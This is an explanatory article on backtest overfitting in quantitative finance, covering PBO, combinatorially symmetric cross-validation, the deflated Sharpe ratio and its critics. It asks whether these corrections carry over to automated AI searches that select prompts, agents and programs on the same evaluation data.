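# Backtest overfitting in AI search: does the probability of backtest overfitting apply to systems evolved and selected on the same evaluation data?

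## Why does the best of many tries look better than it is?

Backtest overfitting is the mistake of picking a trading strategy because it fits chance patterns in one period of market history, then expecting it to earn money afterwards. It happens most easily when researchers try many strategies on the same prices and keep the best one, because the best result usually reflects luck as well as quality, and sometimes luck alone. Researchers in quantitative finance, which uses statistical models to invest, have worked on the problem for decades and have several corrections for it. Automated searches in AI now pick prompts, programs and neural networks in much the same way, which raises the question of whether those corrections also apply to them.

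A *backtest* simulates how a trading strategy would have performed on past market data. Analysts usually summarise the result with the *Sharpe ratio*, which is the strategy's mean return minus the return on a riskless asset such as a government note, divided by the standard deviation of the strategy's returns. A strategy that beats the riskless asset by an average of 8 per cent a year, with a standard deviation of 16 per cent, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Analysts who start from daily or monthly returns annualise the ratio by multiplying it by the square root of the number of returns in a year, which puts fast and slow strategies on the same scale.

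Finance and machine learning have different words for the same things. A *candidate* is one strategy, model, prompt or agent design, and a *trial* is one scoring of a candidate. *Selection data*, which finance calls in-sample data, are the data used to score candidates and choose the winner. *Held-out data*, which finance calls out-of-sample data, played no part in building or choosing the candidates. If a researcher compares fifty strategies on prices from 2010 to 2017 and then runs the winner once on prices from 2018 to 2021, the first period is the selection data and the second is the held-out data.

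### Merit and luck

Any measured score is the sum of what Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, calls genuine edge, which tends to repeat on data the search never touched, and selection luck, which does not. For a candidate that nobody picked for its score, luck is as likely to hurt as to help. But a candidate with the top score usually got there through both edge and luck, so its luck is positive on average. This upward bias is the *winner's curse*. On held-out data the winner gets a fresh draw of luck, which averages zero, so its score tends to fall back towards its genuine edge. A candidate's *inflation* is its score on selection data minus its score on held-out data.

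Statisticians already knew about this effect. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, trace it through the breeder's equation in genetics, the "optimizer's curse" in decision analysis, and online experiments in which web companies launch whichever version of a page did best.

The size of the bias depends on how noisy each score is and how many candidates there are. A Sharpe ratio is noisy because it is estimated from a limited history. Lo (2002) derived its distribution in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*. For a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio is near zero, the standard error of the annualised figure is about $1/\sqrt{y}$ for $y$ years of data, so four years give a standard error of about 0.5. Switching from monthly to daily prices barely helps, because the error depends on the number of years.

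Suppose a researcher has 100 worthless strategies whose results are independent. Their measured Sharpe ratios over four years will form a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. About two will land above 1.0 by chance. The highest will be, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, which is a Sharpe ratio of 1.25, high enough to attract many investors.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for the expected best of $N$ independent worthless strategies:

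$$\text{expected best Sharpe ratio} \approx \frac{0.423\, z(1/N) + 0.577\, z(1/(eN))}{\sqrt{y}}$$

Here $z(p)$ is the point on the standard bell curve that a random draw exceeds with probability $p$, and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The top of the fraction is how many standard errors above zero the luckiest candidate scores.

| Worthless strategies tried | Best Sharpe ratio, 1 year of data | 4 years | 16 years |
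|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.63 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 2.43 | 1.22 |

(The rows for 10 and 100 rest on the exact values in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an online reference page. The other two come from the approximation, which runs slightly high: it gives 1.57 for ten tries and one year, against an exact 1.54.)

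The bias grows very slowly with the number of tries, and most of it comes early. Ten tries on four years of data already produce a spurious Sharpe ratio of 0.77, and a thousand tries only about double that. Cutting the record from sixteen years to four also doubles the bias. Bailey and colleagues use the formula to calculate how many tries it takes before the best of several worthless strategies should show a Sharpe ratio of 1. The answer is 45 with five years of data and seven with two.

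They also ran the experiment on 1,000 made-up daily prices, about four years' worth, generated as a random walk so that no trading rule could have any real merit. They then tried 8,800 versions of a simple monthly rule, varying the day of entry, the holding period, the loss at which to exit, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard significance test that treated it as the only one tried put the chance that its true Sharpe ratio was below zero at under 1 per cent.

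By the formula, the best of 8,800 independent tries should have been near 1.9, but the best found was 1.27. The tries were not independent, because a rule that buys on the eleventh and holds for four days makes nearly the same trades as one that buys on the eleventh and holds for five. The *effective number of trials* is the number of independent trials that would produce as much selection luck as the correlated ones actually run. Here it is roughly a hundred, since the best of that many independent tries would be about 1.27, though one random series is not enough to determine the number precisely.

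Candidates are rarely all worthless, so the winner's lead is usually partly real. If true merit varies across candidates with standard deviation $s$, and measurement noise has standard deviation $e$, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is, on average, $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$ in the simplest version of the model that Hu and Tang use. Suppose 100 strategies, again measured over four years, have true Sharpe ratios that average zero with a standard deviation of 0.25. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the real share is one fifth. The winner's measured Sharpe ratio will be about 1.40, of which 0.28 is merit and 1.12 is luck. Picking the top scorer is still right, because 0.28 is better than the zero expected from a random pick, but the measured 1.40 greatly overstates the winner's merit.

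The same arithmetic applies outside markets. If 100 language-model prompts each have an even chance of answering each of 100 test questions correctly, the standard error of each score is five percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best prompt would score around 62 or 63 percent, even though its true accuracy is 50 percent. In practice, the prompts are tested on the same questions and are often rewrites of one another, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller.

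### Three errors that go by one name

People use "overfitting" and similar terms loosely to describe at least three different errors. These errors need to be treated separately because fixing one may not fix the others.

Fitting parameters to noise happens within a single candidate. A regression with forty coefficients and fifty months of data will fit nearly every month closely but will probably predict the fifty-first badly. Textbook remedies, such as penalties for extra parameters, target this kind of overfitting.

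The best of many candidates can look good by luck, even if none of them was fitted to the data. If a hundred people each guess six coin flips, at least one will probably get all six right. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) defines its measure of this selection effect, PBO, as the probability that the candidate ranked first in-sample ranks below the median candidate out-of-sample. "In-sample" here means the data used to choose among strategies, not the period used to estimate a strategy's internal model.

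The distinction between these two errors is not sharp. Adjusting the four settings of the monthly trading rule looks like parameter fitting if we treat it as a single rule, and like selection if we treat it as 8,800 finished rules. In practice, the classification depends on whether the researcher scores each combination of settings as a separate candidate and keeps the score.

Leakage is a different kind of failure, in which information from the future gets into the test and invalidates it, as when a simulated strategy uses Monday's closing price to decide whether to buy at Monday's open. Language models add a new source of leakage, since a model may have read about the test period during its training. Corrections for selection luck do not catch leakage. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gençay (2026) planted a strategy that could see the future among otherwise honest ones. It had a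 Sharpe ratio of 35 and passed both PBO and the deflated Sharpe ratio, which corrects for the number of trials. Both methods detect an edge that fails to repeat, but a strategy that sees the future keeps its edge in every part of the record. Held-out data do not help either if they contain the same leak. Bailey and colleagues warned of this limit from the start: if a backtest uses wrong trading costs, or data that nobody had at the time, any assessment of it will rest on the same flawed information.

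### Searches that run themselves

An automated search repeats a short cycle. A program proposes a candidate, often by altering the best one so far, scores it on a fixed set of data, and keeps it if the score went up. This is a *guided search*, meaning that the scores of earlier candidates shape the later ones. Hu and Tang find this cycle in systems that rewrite their own instructions, in agents that revise their own tools and memories, and in searches over computer programs. In March 2026, for example, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left a coding agent to improve the training code of a small language model. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent ran 700 experiments over two days and found 20 improvements. The same 20 changes then sped up the training of a larger model by 11 per cent, which is decent evidence that they were not all luck, since the agent had not been tuning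 that model. But most searches leave behind only a winner and its score. The other trials can go unreported without anyone hiding them, because they take place inside the loop. Gençay points out that an agent searching for trading strategies performs dozens of implicit backtests before its operator sees a single number.

Papers on trading with language models often don't report how many candidates were tested. Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, audited 91 papers, 75 of which contained a trading test. Of those 75, 39 did not discuss their search. Thirty reported a trial count or a corrected result, more than Zhang had predicted, but 13 of the counts were reruns of one configuration with different random seeds. Reruns measure how much one candidate's score varies, but don't show the number of candidates in the search. Excluding these leaves only 17 papers,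 or 23 per cent, that disclosed the size of their search or adjusted for it. The papers come from one curated collection and language models classified them, so the exact shares are uncertain, but a fair amount of error would still leave most papers without this disclosure or adjustment.

Without the number of tries, a reader cannot tell how much of the best result is due to luck. An old mail fraud illustrates the problem. A forecaster writes to 10,240 people, telling half of them that the market will rise next month and the other half that it will fall. Each month the forecaster drops everyone who got the wrong letter and splits the rest again. After ten months, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts in a row. Their evidence is accurate but worthless, because they do not know how many other letters went out. An automated search can mislead its operator in the same way, even though nobody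 intends to deceive.

AI search has recognisably the same selection problem that finance has studied, but it is less clear that finance's tools fit. Bailey and colleagues designed PBO for a researcher choosing one strategy from a set of finished ones, with a full performance record for each. For guided searches, they advise counting only the final outcome of each search as a trial, not the intermediate steps. But an evolved prompt or agent is the product of those steps, perhaps hundreds of them, each a choice made on the same evaluation data. And if the search ran only once, there are no other final outcomes to compare it with.

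## How is the probability of backtest overfitting calculated?

To learn how the best of many strategies usually performs after it is picked, a researcher would ideally repeat the selection on dozens of fresh market histories, but there is only one history. Bailey and colleagues therefore split that history into pieces. They select the best strategy on half of the pieces, measure how it performs on the other half, and repeat this for every possible choice of half the pieces.

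Practitioners more often set aside a single test period. Bailey and colleagues object that the researcher usually knows already what worked in that period, and that one short period can make a bad strategy look good or a good one look bad. For a strategy that trades weekly, they would not use a single test period with less than 20 years of data. They also object that this method ignores how many strategies the researcher tried. That objection is weaker, because if the winning strategy is run only once on an untouched period, its luck there is independent of the luck that helped it win, however many rivals it beat. The objection does hold if the researcher dislikes the result and goes back to try again.

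### The definition

Suppose there are $N$ candidates, ranked by score from 1 for the worst to $N$ for the best. Write $\bar r_n$ for the rank of candidate $n$ out-of-sample. Then

$$\text{PBO} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} P\left(\bar r_n < \tfrac{N}{2} \,\middle|\, n \text{ wins in-sample}\right) \times P(n \text{ wins in-sample})$$

The sum runs over every candidate because a different period might have had a different winner. A random pick ranks in the lower half about half the time, so a PBO of 0.5 means that choosing the top scorer was no better than choosing at random. A value near 0 means that in-sample winners tend to stay in the upper half. A value near 1 means that choosing the top scorer is worse than choosing at random, because the in-sample winner nearly always falls into the lower half.

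### The procedure

The formula needs probabilities that nobody knows. *Combinatorially symmetric cross-validation* (CSCV) estimates them from the record itself:

1. Put the returns in a table with $T$ rows, one for each period, and $N$ columns, one for each candidate. Every row must cover the same dates for all candidates.
2. Cut the table crosswise into $S$ blocks of equal length, where $S$ is an even number.
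3. Choose $S/2$ of the blocks and join them in their original order. This is the in-sample half, and the remaining blocks are the out-of-sample half.
4. Score all the candidates on the in-sample half and find the winner. Then rank all the candidates on the other half and note the winner's rank there, $\bar r$. Its relative rank is $\omega = \bar r/(N+1)$.
5. Convert the relative rank to a logit, $\lambda = \ln\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}$, which is zero in the middle of the field, positive above it and negative below.
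6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every possible choice of blocks. The estimated PBO is the share of splits with a logit at or below zero.

Dividing by $N+1$ in step 4 keeps $\omega$ below 1, where the logit would be infinite. PBO can be calculated without the logit, since the logit is zero or negative exactly when $\omega$ is one half or less. Bailey and colleagues use the logit to plot the distribution of outcomes, which shows whether the winners failed narrowly or badly.

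Splitting $S$ blocks into equal halves gives $\binom{S}{S/2}$ splits, which is 6 for four blocks, 924 for twelve and 12,870 for sixteen. (The paper's draft misprints the last figure as 12,780.) Each division of the record appears twice, with the halves swapped, which is why the method is called symmetric. Because the halves are equal, the winner's two scores are about equally noisy, so a drop from one to the other can't come from a shorter test period.

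*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* usually sets $S$ to 16. With four years of daily returns, each block then covers one quarter, which is long enough to preserve weekly and monthly patterns. More blocks give more splits but break up any pattern that lasts longer than a block. Because each split uses only half the rows to choose a strategy, the paper recommends collecting twice as much history as the researcher would otherwise use for that choice.

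The number of columns also matters. *Mitigating Return Drag and Regime Whipsaws in Sector Rotation* (2026) runs all 12,870 splits on 65 monthly returns from nine settings of one strategy, so its blocks are about four months long and a winner's relative rank can take only nine values. Because nine is odd, the candidate in fifth place has a logit of zero and counts as a failure. Choosing a setting at random would therefore give a PBO of 5/9, or 0.56, instead of 0.5. Bailey and colleagues say that an investor who cares about PBO values below 0.1 needs far more than ten candidates.

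What counts as a column depends on what the researcher selects. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of how researchers backtest AI trading systems, gives the example of four prompts combined with three memory settings, with five runs of each combination. A researcher who picks the combination with the best average chooses among 12 candidates, while one who picks the best single run chooses among 60. Either way, the calculation needs the full return series, which a reader can't reconstruct from the averages in a published table.

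### A small example

Take three candidates and four blocks, and let the score be the sum of the returns.

| Candidate | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 5 | −5 | −4 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Z | −2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

There are six ways to choose two blocks out of four.

| In-sample blocks | In-sample scores (X, Y, Z) | Winner | Out-of-sample scores (X, Y, Z) | Winner's place | Logit |
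|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 11, 5, −2 | X | −9, 3, 7 | last | −1.10 |
| 1 and 3 | 1, 3, 1 | Y | 1, 5, 4 | first | 1.10 |
| 1 and 4 | 2, 4, 2 | Y | 0, 4, 3 | first | 1.10 |
| 2 and 3 | 0, 4, 3 | Y | 2, 4, 2 | first | 1.10 |
| 2 and 4 | 1, 5, 4 | Y | 1, 3, 1 | first | 1.10 |
| 3 and 4 | −9, 3, 7 | Z | 11, 5, −2 | last | −1.10 |

Ranking last gives $\omega = 1/4$ and a logit of $\ln(1/3)$, or −1.10. The winner falls below the median in two of the six splits, so the estimated PBO is one third.

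The one-in-three PBO describes the practice of taking the top scorer from this particular group, not the chance that the chosen strategy is bad. On the full record, the researcher would choose Y, which has the highest total. Y won four of the six contests and came first again in the other half each time. Both failures came from X and Z. PBO does not assess a strategy on its own, and *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) notes that the method applies only when there are several strategies to choose among.

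The other candidates in the group can also change the PBO. If we add three candidates to the example that each lose 10 in every block, X and Z still do as badly as before, but they now finish fourth from the bottom out of six, just above the middle, so the PBO drops from one third to zero. Bailey and colleagues warn against such padding and say that a researcher should never try an obviously flawed candidate.

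Conversely, if all the candidates are similarly good, the ranking among them is mostly noise and PBO will be high, even though any of them would have made money. Bailey and colleagues describe this case as overfitting among skilful strategies.

### What pure noise should give

Bailey and colleagues tested the estimate on random daily returns, 1,000 for each of 100 candidates. They gave 99 of the candidates a Sharpe ratio of zero and varied the Sharpe ratio of the last one. They then repeated the test with twice as many candidates and with twice as much data.

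| Sharpe ratio of the last candidate | PBO, 100 candidates and 1,000 days | 200 candidates | 2,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |
| 1 | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.04 |

As expected, PBO falls when one candidate is truly better, rises a little with more competing candidates, and falls a lot with more data. The top row looks odd, though, because if all the candidates are worthless, choosing the one that scores best should be no better or worse than choosing at random, which would make PBO about 0.5.

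The winner fails in practically every split because of how the authors made the columns. They drew each column at random, then shifted it so that its Sharpe ratio over the full 1,000 days was exactly zero. A column whose returns add up to zero must lose in one half whatever it gained in the other. The candidate with the best first half therefore has the worst second half, or very nearly (the Sharpe ratio also depends on volatility, which differs slightly between halves).

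Real noise has no such constraint. If returns are independent from day to day, good performance in the first half doesn't predict performance in the second, so the winner is equally likely to finish at any rank and the expected PBO is 0.5. The constraint also inflates the PBO in the middle row. By a rough calculation, a single candidate with a Sharpe ratio of 1 among 99 worthless ones would give a PBO of a little under 0.5 without the constraint, rather than 0.7 to 0.8.

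The guide to a free R package, *Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, uses the same convention. Its example generates 100 columns of noise, shifts them all to the same mean, and reports a PBO of exactly 1 as the expected result for random data. A user who takes this example as a benchmark might find a PBO of 0.5 mildly encouraging, when worthless candidates should produce that value.

Bailey and colleagues' other experiment is closer to practice. They return to the calendar rule with 8,800 versions, the best of which had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27 on a random walk, this time without shifting the columns. The PBO was 55 per cent, close to what chance alone would give. The winner had an in-sample Sharpe ratio between 1 and 2.2 in every split, but it lost money out-of-sample in about 53 per cent of splits.

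They then built a second price series with a real pattern, by raising the average return on the first five trading days of each month by a quarter of a standard deviation. The best rule was now to buy on the first day and hold for four, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.54. Sharpe ratios of 1.27 and 1.54 would give an investor little reason to trust one backtest and not the other. But the PBO of the second was 13 per cent, and the winner lost money out of sample in only 13 per cent of splits. This is the paper's best demonstration of the method, though it uses only one random series of each kind.

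### How accurate is the estimate?

Bailey and colleagues also checked CSCV against two other ways of calculating the same probability. First, they generated 1,000 separate tables, split each in half once, and counted how often the winner fell below the median. Second, they calculated the probability from the theoretical distribution of the highest of many random scores. They did this for many combinations of Sharpe ratio, record length and number of candidates.

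CSCV estimates differed from the theoretical figure by an average of 2.1 percentage points and a median of 0.7. The largest difference was 9.9 points, where CSCV gave 24.7 per cent instead of 14.8. Nearly all the errors were overestimates of overfitting.

These results are good, but they show only that CSCV agrees with a simple split on data in which one half determines the other. The code for the 1,000 tables shifts every column to a fixed full-record Sharpe ratio, as the first simulations did, and the theoretical calculation assumes the same constraint. The comparison therefore can't show how far off CSCV would be on data without that constraint. The February 2015 revision of the paper no longer has the simulations or the accuracy check in its main text.

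The estimate would also vary from one market history to another. Bailey and colleagues put its standard error at less than 0.0045 for sixteen blocks, using the formula for a proportion and treating the 12,870 logits as independent observations. The logits are not independent, since they all come from the same sixteen blocks. Koshiyama and Firoozye (2019) make this one of their two main criticisms in *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties*. The same blocks recur in different halves, so the results are highly correlated, and this affects any standard error or significance test based on them.

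Suppose there are only two candidates and both are worthless. One will still be ahead over the full record by luck. If its lead is large compared with the usual noise in such a lead, the same candidate will win both halves in most splits and PBO will be low. If the lead is small, the halves will often disagree and PBO will be high. Working out the probabilities shows that the estimate is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is about 0.29, more than sixty times the authors' figure. Having more candidates should narrow the range, but using more splits hardly helps because it adds no data.

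### Three companion measures

CSCV records the winner's score in both halves of every split, and Bailey and colleagues draw three more measures from these pairs.

The first is *performance degradation*. The analyst plots the winner's out-of-sample score against its in-sample score, one point per split, and fits a straight line. The authors expect the line to slope downwards in most practical cases, which they interpret as a sign that a strategy tuned closely to past noise does worse afterwards. The slope deserves less weight than they give it. In the example above, Y's four wins pair in-sample scores of 3, 4, 4 and 5 with out-of-sample scores of 5, 4, 4 and 3. These points fall on a line with a slope of −1, even though Y was the good candidate, because the two halves must add up to Y's total of 8. When scores are sums, even an excellent strategy that won every split would have a slope of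 exactly −1.

The *probability of loss* is the share of splits in which the winner's out-of-sample score is negative. PBO, by contrast, compares the winner only with its rivals. If every candidate loses money but the winner always loses least, PBO is zero and the probability of loss is 100 per cent. Bailey and colleagues say that such a strategy is poor for reasons other than overfitting. The two measures agree in two of their examples. In one, PBO was 74 per cent and the winner lost money in about 78 per cent of splits, despite in-sample Sharpe ratios between 1 and 3. In the other, a real investment strategy, PBO was about 4 per cent and the probability of loss about 3 per cent.

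*Stochastic dominance* compares the winner's out-of-sample scores, over all splits, with those of all the candidates. The winner has first-order dominance if, for every possible score, it is at least as likely as a randomly chosen candidate to reach that score, and more likely for at least one. Anyone who prefers more money to less would then choose the winner. Second-order dominance is easier to meet because it requires only that every risk-averse investor would prefer the winner.

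Unlike PBO, which only counts failures, this measure also reflects their size. In the three-candidate example, the winner's out-of-sample scores are −9, 5, 4, 4, 3 and −2, which average 0.83. A candidate drawn at random would average 2.5. Selecting the top scorer beat the median in four of the six splits, giving a PBO of one third, but did worse on average than choosing at random because X's failure was so large.

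### The 5 per cent convention

Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if its PBO is above 0.05, a cut-off borrowed from significance testing. They also mention less strict uses, such as weighting each strategy in a portfolio by one minus its PBO. They warn against searching for the strategy with the lowest PBO.

The cut-off is strict enough to reject good strategies. The calendar rule with a real monthly pattern had a PBO of 13 per cent, and the authors concluded that CSCV had correctly recognised the backtest as valid, yet their own convention would have required an investor to reject it. The simulated candidate had a Sharpe ratio of 2, which most fund managers would consider very good, but its PBO was 0.1 to 0.2 with 1,000 days of data and it passed only with 2,000 days. A low PBO is decent evidence that the ranking is meaningful, but a PBO of 0.15 is weak grounds for rejecting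 a strategy, particularly if the record is short or the competing strategies are also good.

### Criticism and a Bayesian alternative

Koshiyama and Firoozye's other main criticism concerns how CSCV treats time. Bailey and colleagues say that CSCV respects time dependence because it keeps each block whole and the blocks in order. But a half made of blocks 1 and 3 joins the end of one period to the start of a much later one. Koshiyama and Firoozye grant that daily returns tend to be only weakly correlated over time, which limits the problem. Bailey and colleagues accept that the method can mislead when a strategy's results are strongly correlated over time, especially with many blocks.

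The three-candidate example shows a related weakness. Only the first of its six splits matches an investor's situation, with the candidate chosen on the first half of history and tested on the second, and in that split the choice failed badly. CSCV gives this split the same weight as each of the four that mix early and late blocks, where the fall of X and the rise of Z largely cancel out. If markets are changing, the mixed splits will make selection look safer than it is.

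*A Bayesian Approach to Measurement of Backtest Overfitting* (Witzany, 2021) argues that CSCV is biased in both directions, depending on the candidates. The method is too pessimistic when all of them have average returns close to zero over the full record, for the same reason that the first simulation gave a PBO of 1. It is too optimistic when one candidate performs far better than the others. CSCV only reshuffles returns that occurred, so a lucky run that raised one candidate's average gets spread over both halves and looks like lasting merit.

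Witzany instead treats the true averages as unknown. He assumes that the candidates' returns follow a joint normal distribution and uses a standard simulation method to draw many sets of averages and correlations consistent with the data. For each set, he generates an artificial backtest and an artificial future, picks the winner of the backtest, and checks its rank in the artificial future. His second version adds the possibility that many candidates have a true average of exactly zero. This lets him estimate the chance that the chosen strategy is a false discovery, which CSCV can't do.

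He tried the methods on 200 trading rules applied to 1,000 days of the S&P 500, from June 2009 to May 2013. The best rule returned over 21 per cent a year, with a Sharpe ratio of about 1.2. Over the next 1,000 days, its average return was −5.21 per cent.

| Method | Estimated PBO |
|---|---|
| CSCV | 0.323 |
| Bootstrap (rebuilds price histories from random stretches of the real one) | 0.44 |
| Bayesian, simple version | 0.168 |
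| Bayesian, allowing for zero averages | 0.395 |

All four figures are below 0.5, but the rule later lost money. A single outcome can't show which estimate was best. The figures also aren't quite comparable, because CSCV used 500 days for selection and 500 for testing, while the other methods simulated 1,000 days for each, and a longer record lowers PBO. The second Bayesian version gave a false discovery probability of about 55 per cent, which would have been a useful warning.

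Witzany then altered the data to test the biases. When he raised the best rule's return by 19 percentage points a year, CSCV gave the most optimistic estimates of its future Sharpe ratio and chance of loss. When he replaced the rules' average returns with small random ones, CSCV showed the opposite bias, and the in-sample winner tended to come last out of sample. The simple Bayesian version also did badly in this second test, as the only method whose results did not indicate that every rule was worthless.

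The case for the Bayesian approach therefore depends on the second version, which has its own drawbacks. The analyst has to assume a distribution for the returns and either specify in advance how common worthless strategies are or estimate it with further assumptions. The method must also estimate how each candidate's returns move with every other's, which in the form Witzany uses requires more periods than candidates. A sample of 1,000 days is enough for 200 rules but not for 8,800. CSCV needs none of these assumptions and works with any number of candidates, which probably explains much of its appeal.

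Bailey and colleagues do not appear to have replied in print to Witzany or to Koshiyama and Firoozye, but they had already conceded part of the criticism in their paper. They present CSCV as one of several ways to estimate PBO, and say that a method built around a specific model of returns is likely to be more accurate when the researcher knows enough to specify one.

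## How else does finance correct for many trials, and are the corrections needed?

PBO compares the winner only with the other strategies tried, but an investor also needs to know whether the winner's score is higher than luck would explain. Finance has several tests for this, though researchers have long disagreed about how much luck there is to correct for.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The *deflated Sharpe ratio* (DSR), which Bailey and López de Prado introduced in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2014), corrects for the number of trials and for returns that do not follow a bell curve. The first step is to calculate a threshold, which is the Sharpe ratio to expect from the best of $N$ worthless trials:

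$$SR_0 = \sqrt{V}\,\big[0.423\, z(1/N) + 0.577\, z(1/(eN))\big]$$

$V$ is the variance of the trials' Sharpe ratios, so $\sqrt{V}$ is their standard deviation, or spread. The bracket is the same multiplier as in the formula for the best of many worthless strategies. For 100 trials it is 2.53, so a spread of 0.5 gives a threshold of about 1.27. (Entering 0.5 as the variance by mistake would give 1.79.)

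The second step tests whether the winner's Sharpe ratio, $SR$, is far enough above the threshold:

$$\text{DSR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(SR - SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1 - \gamma_3\, SR + \frac{\gamma_4 - 1}{4}\, SR^2}}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of returns, and $\Phi$ converts a number of standard errors into a probability. Both Sharpe ratios must match the frequency of the returns, so with daily returns the analyst divides the annual figures by the square root of 252. The skewness $\gamma_3$ is negative for a strategy with many small gains and a few large losses. The kurtosis $\gamma_4$ is 3 for a normal distribution and higher if extreme returns are more common. Negative skewness and high kurtosis both increase the denominator, which lowers the DSR of any strategy whose Sharpe ratio is above the threshold.

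Suppose the best of those 100 trials has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.0 over four years of daily data. If returns are normally distributed, its DSR is 0.93, just below the usual threshold of 0.95, and it would need a Sharpe ratio of about 2.1 to reach that threshold. If returns instead have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10, the DSR at a Sharpe ratio of 2.0 falls to 0.89.

A researcher who tests only one strategy, specified in advance, has a threshold of zero, because a single random draw is zero on average. (The approximation breaks down at $N = 1$, so software has to set the threshold to zero directly.) A Sharpe ratio of about 0.82 over the same four years is then enough. Gençay treats this as a reward for starting from a hypothesis instead of a broad search.

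The reward depends on counting the trials accurately. Gençay entered a human trader's rules for trading gold as a single trial. The rules earned 34 per cent from 2007 to 2016 and scored 0.85, then lost 13 per cent from 2017 to 2025, while gold returned 257 per cent. But the trader developed the rules between 2007 and 2016, so the true number of trials was probably more than one.

A DSR of 0.93 means that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio equalled the threshold would have had a 93 per cent chance of scoring lower than this one did. People often misread it as a 93 per cent chance that the strategy works, but that chance also depends on how common good strategies are. A blog guide with code, *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), equates the DSR with the probability that the true Sharpe ratio is positive. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, in *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, list this confusion among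 five common errors in using the measure.

The test also assumes that returns are independent over time, but calm and turbulent days tend to cluster. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives a standard error that allows for this clustering.

### When the threshold is too high

The DSR treats the whole spread of the trials' scores as luck, but some of it may be real differences in merit. Suppose 100 independent strategies have true Sharpe ratios that average zero with a standard deviation of 1.0, and four years of data add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of 1.12. The winner will score about 2.80 on average, and its true Sharpe ratio will average about 2.24, which is excellent. But the DSR's threshold is 2.83, so a winner with that average score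 gets a DSR slightly below 0.5.

The same thing happens with any mixture of merit and luck. If the measured scores form a bell curve around zero, the best score is, on average, almost equal to the threshold. A high DSR therefore shows that the winner scored unusually well compared with the other candidates, but a low DSR is only weak evidence that the winner has no merit.

In one example from Gençay's experiments, a portfolio that held every stock in equal amounts had a Sharpe ratio of 1.15 from 2017 to 2021. Its DSR was 0.99 in one small comparison and 0.45 in another, where the threshold came from 102 trials with widely spread scores. Gençay prefers the 0.99 because nobody had searched for this portfolio. Adding very bad candidates to a search can thus make the DSR stricter by widening the spread of scores, whereas it can lower PBO.

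Another correction subtracts the expected luck from the winner's score, estimating that luck from the noise alone and ignoring the spread of true Sharpe ratios. Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, tested this and several other estimators on simulated returns, with 10 to 1,000 strategies and two to eight years of data. The subtraction removed too much when true Sharpe ratios followed a bell curve. In the example with a true standard deviation of 1.0, it would reduce the winner's score from 2.80 to 1.53, although the real merit is 2.24.

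The James–Stein estimator did best in that case. It moves the winner's score towards the average of all candidates by an amount that depends on their spread. It was less accurate than plain subtraction when half the strategies were equally good and the other half equally bad.

### Counting trials that overlap

Both the threshold and the subtraction depend on the effective number of trials. Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating it with principal component analysis, by counting the independent patterns that account for most of the variation in the candidates' returns.

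López de Prado later developed a method that clusters similar strategies and counts each cluster as one trial. The analyst calculates the correlation between every pair of return series, converts the correlations into distances, and groups the strategies that lie close together. The analyst then combines each group into one portfolio, usually giving less weight to the more volatile strategies, and uses the spread of the portfolios' Sharpe ratios in the threshold formula. The method requires the returns of every candidate, including the rejected ones.

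Different clustering rules can give different counts, but a moderate error in the count does little harm because the threshold grows slowly with the number of trials. With a spread of 0.5, miscounting 100 trials by a factor of ten changes the threshold by less than 0.5. An error in the spread, however, changes the threshold proportionally.

### Minimum backtest length

In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey and colleagues turn the formula for the best worthless strategy around. Instead of calculating how high luck will reach, they calculate how many years of data are needed to hold the expected best down to a chosen Sharpe ratio:

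$$\text{minimum years} \approx \left(\frac{0.423\, z(1/N) + 0.577\, z(1/(eN))}{\text{chosen Sharpe ratio}}\right)^2 < \frac{2 \ln N}{(\text{chosen Sharpe ratio})^2}$$

For a Sharpe ratio of 1, this gives 6.4 years for 100 independent trials, 10.6 for 1,000 and about 24 for a million. The simpler expression on the right gives an upper limit of 9.2 years for 100 trials.

Because the calculation uses no returns, a researcher can do it before running any backtests, to decide how many trials to allow. With 45 trials on five years of data, the chance of finding a worthless strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 is about 44 per cent, and it takes about 200 trials to bring the chance above 90 per cent. Bailey and colleagues therefore overstate the risk when they write that anyone who exceeds their limit of 45 is "almost guaranteed" to find such a strategy. They also say that a backtest longer than the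 minimum can still be overfit.

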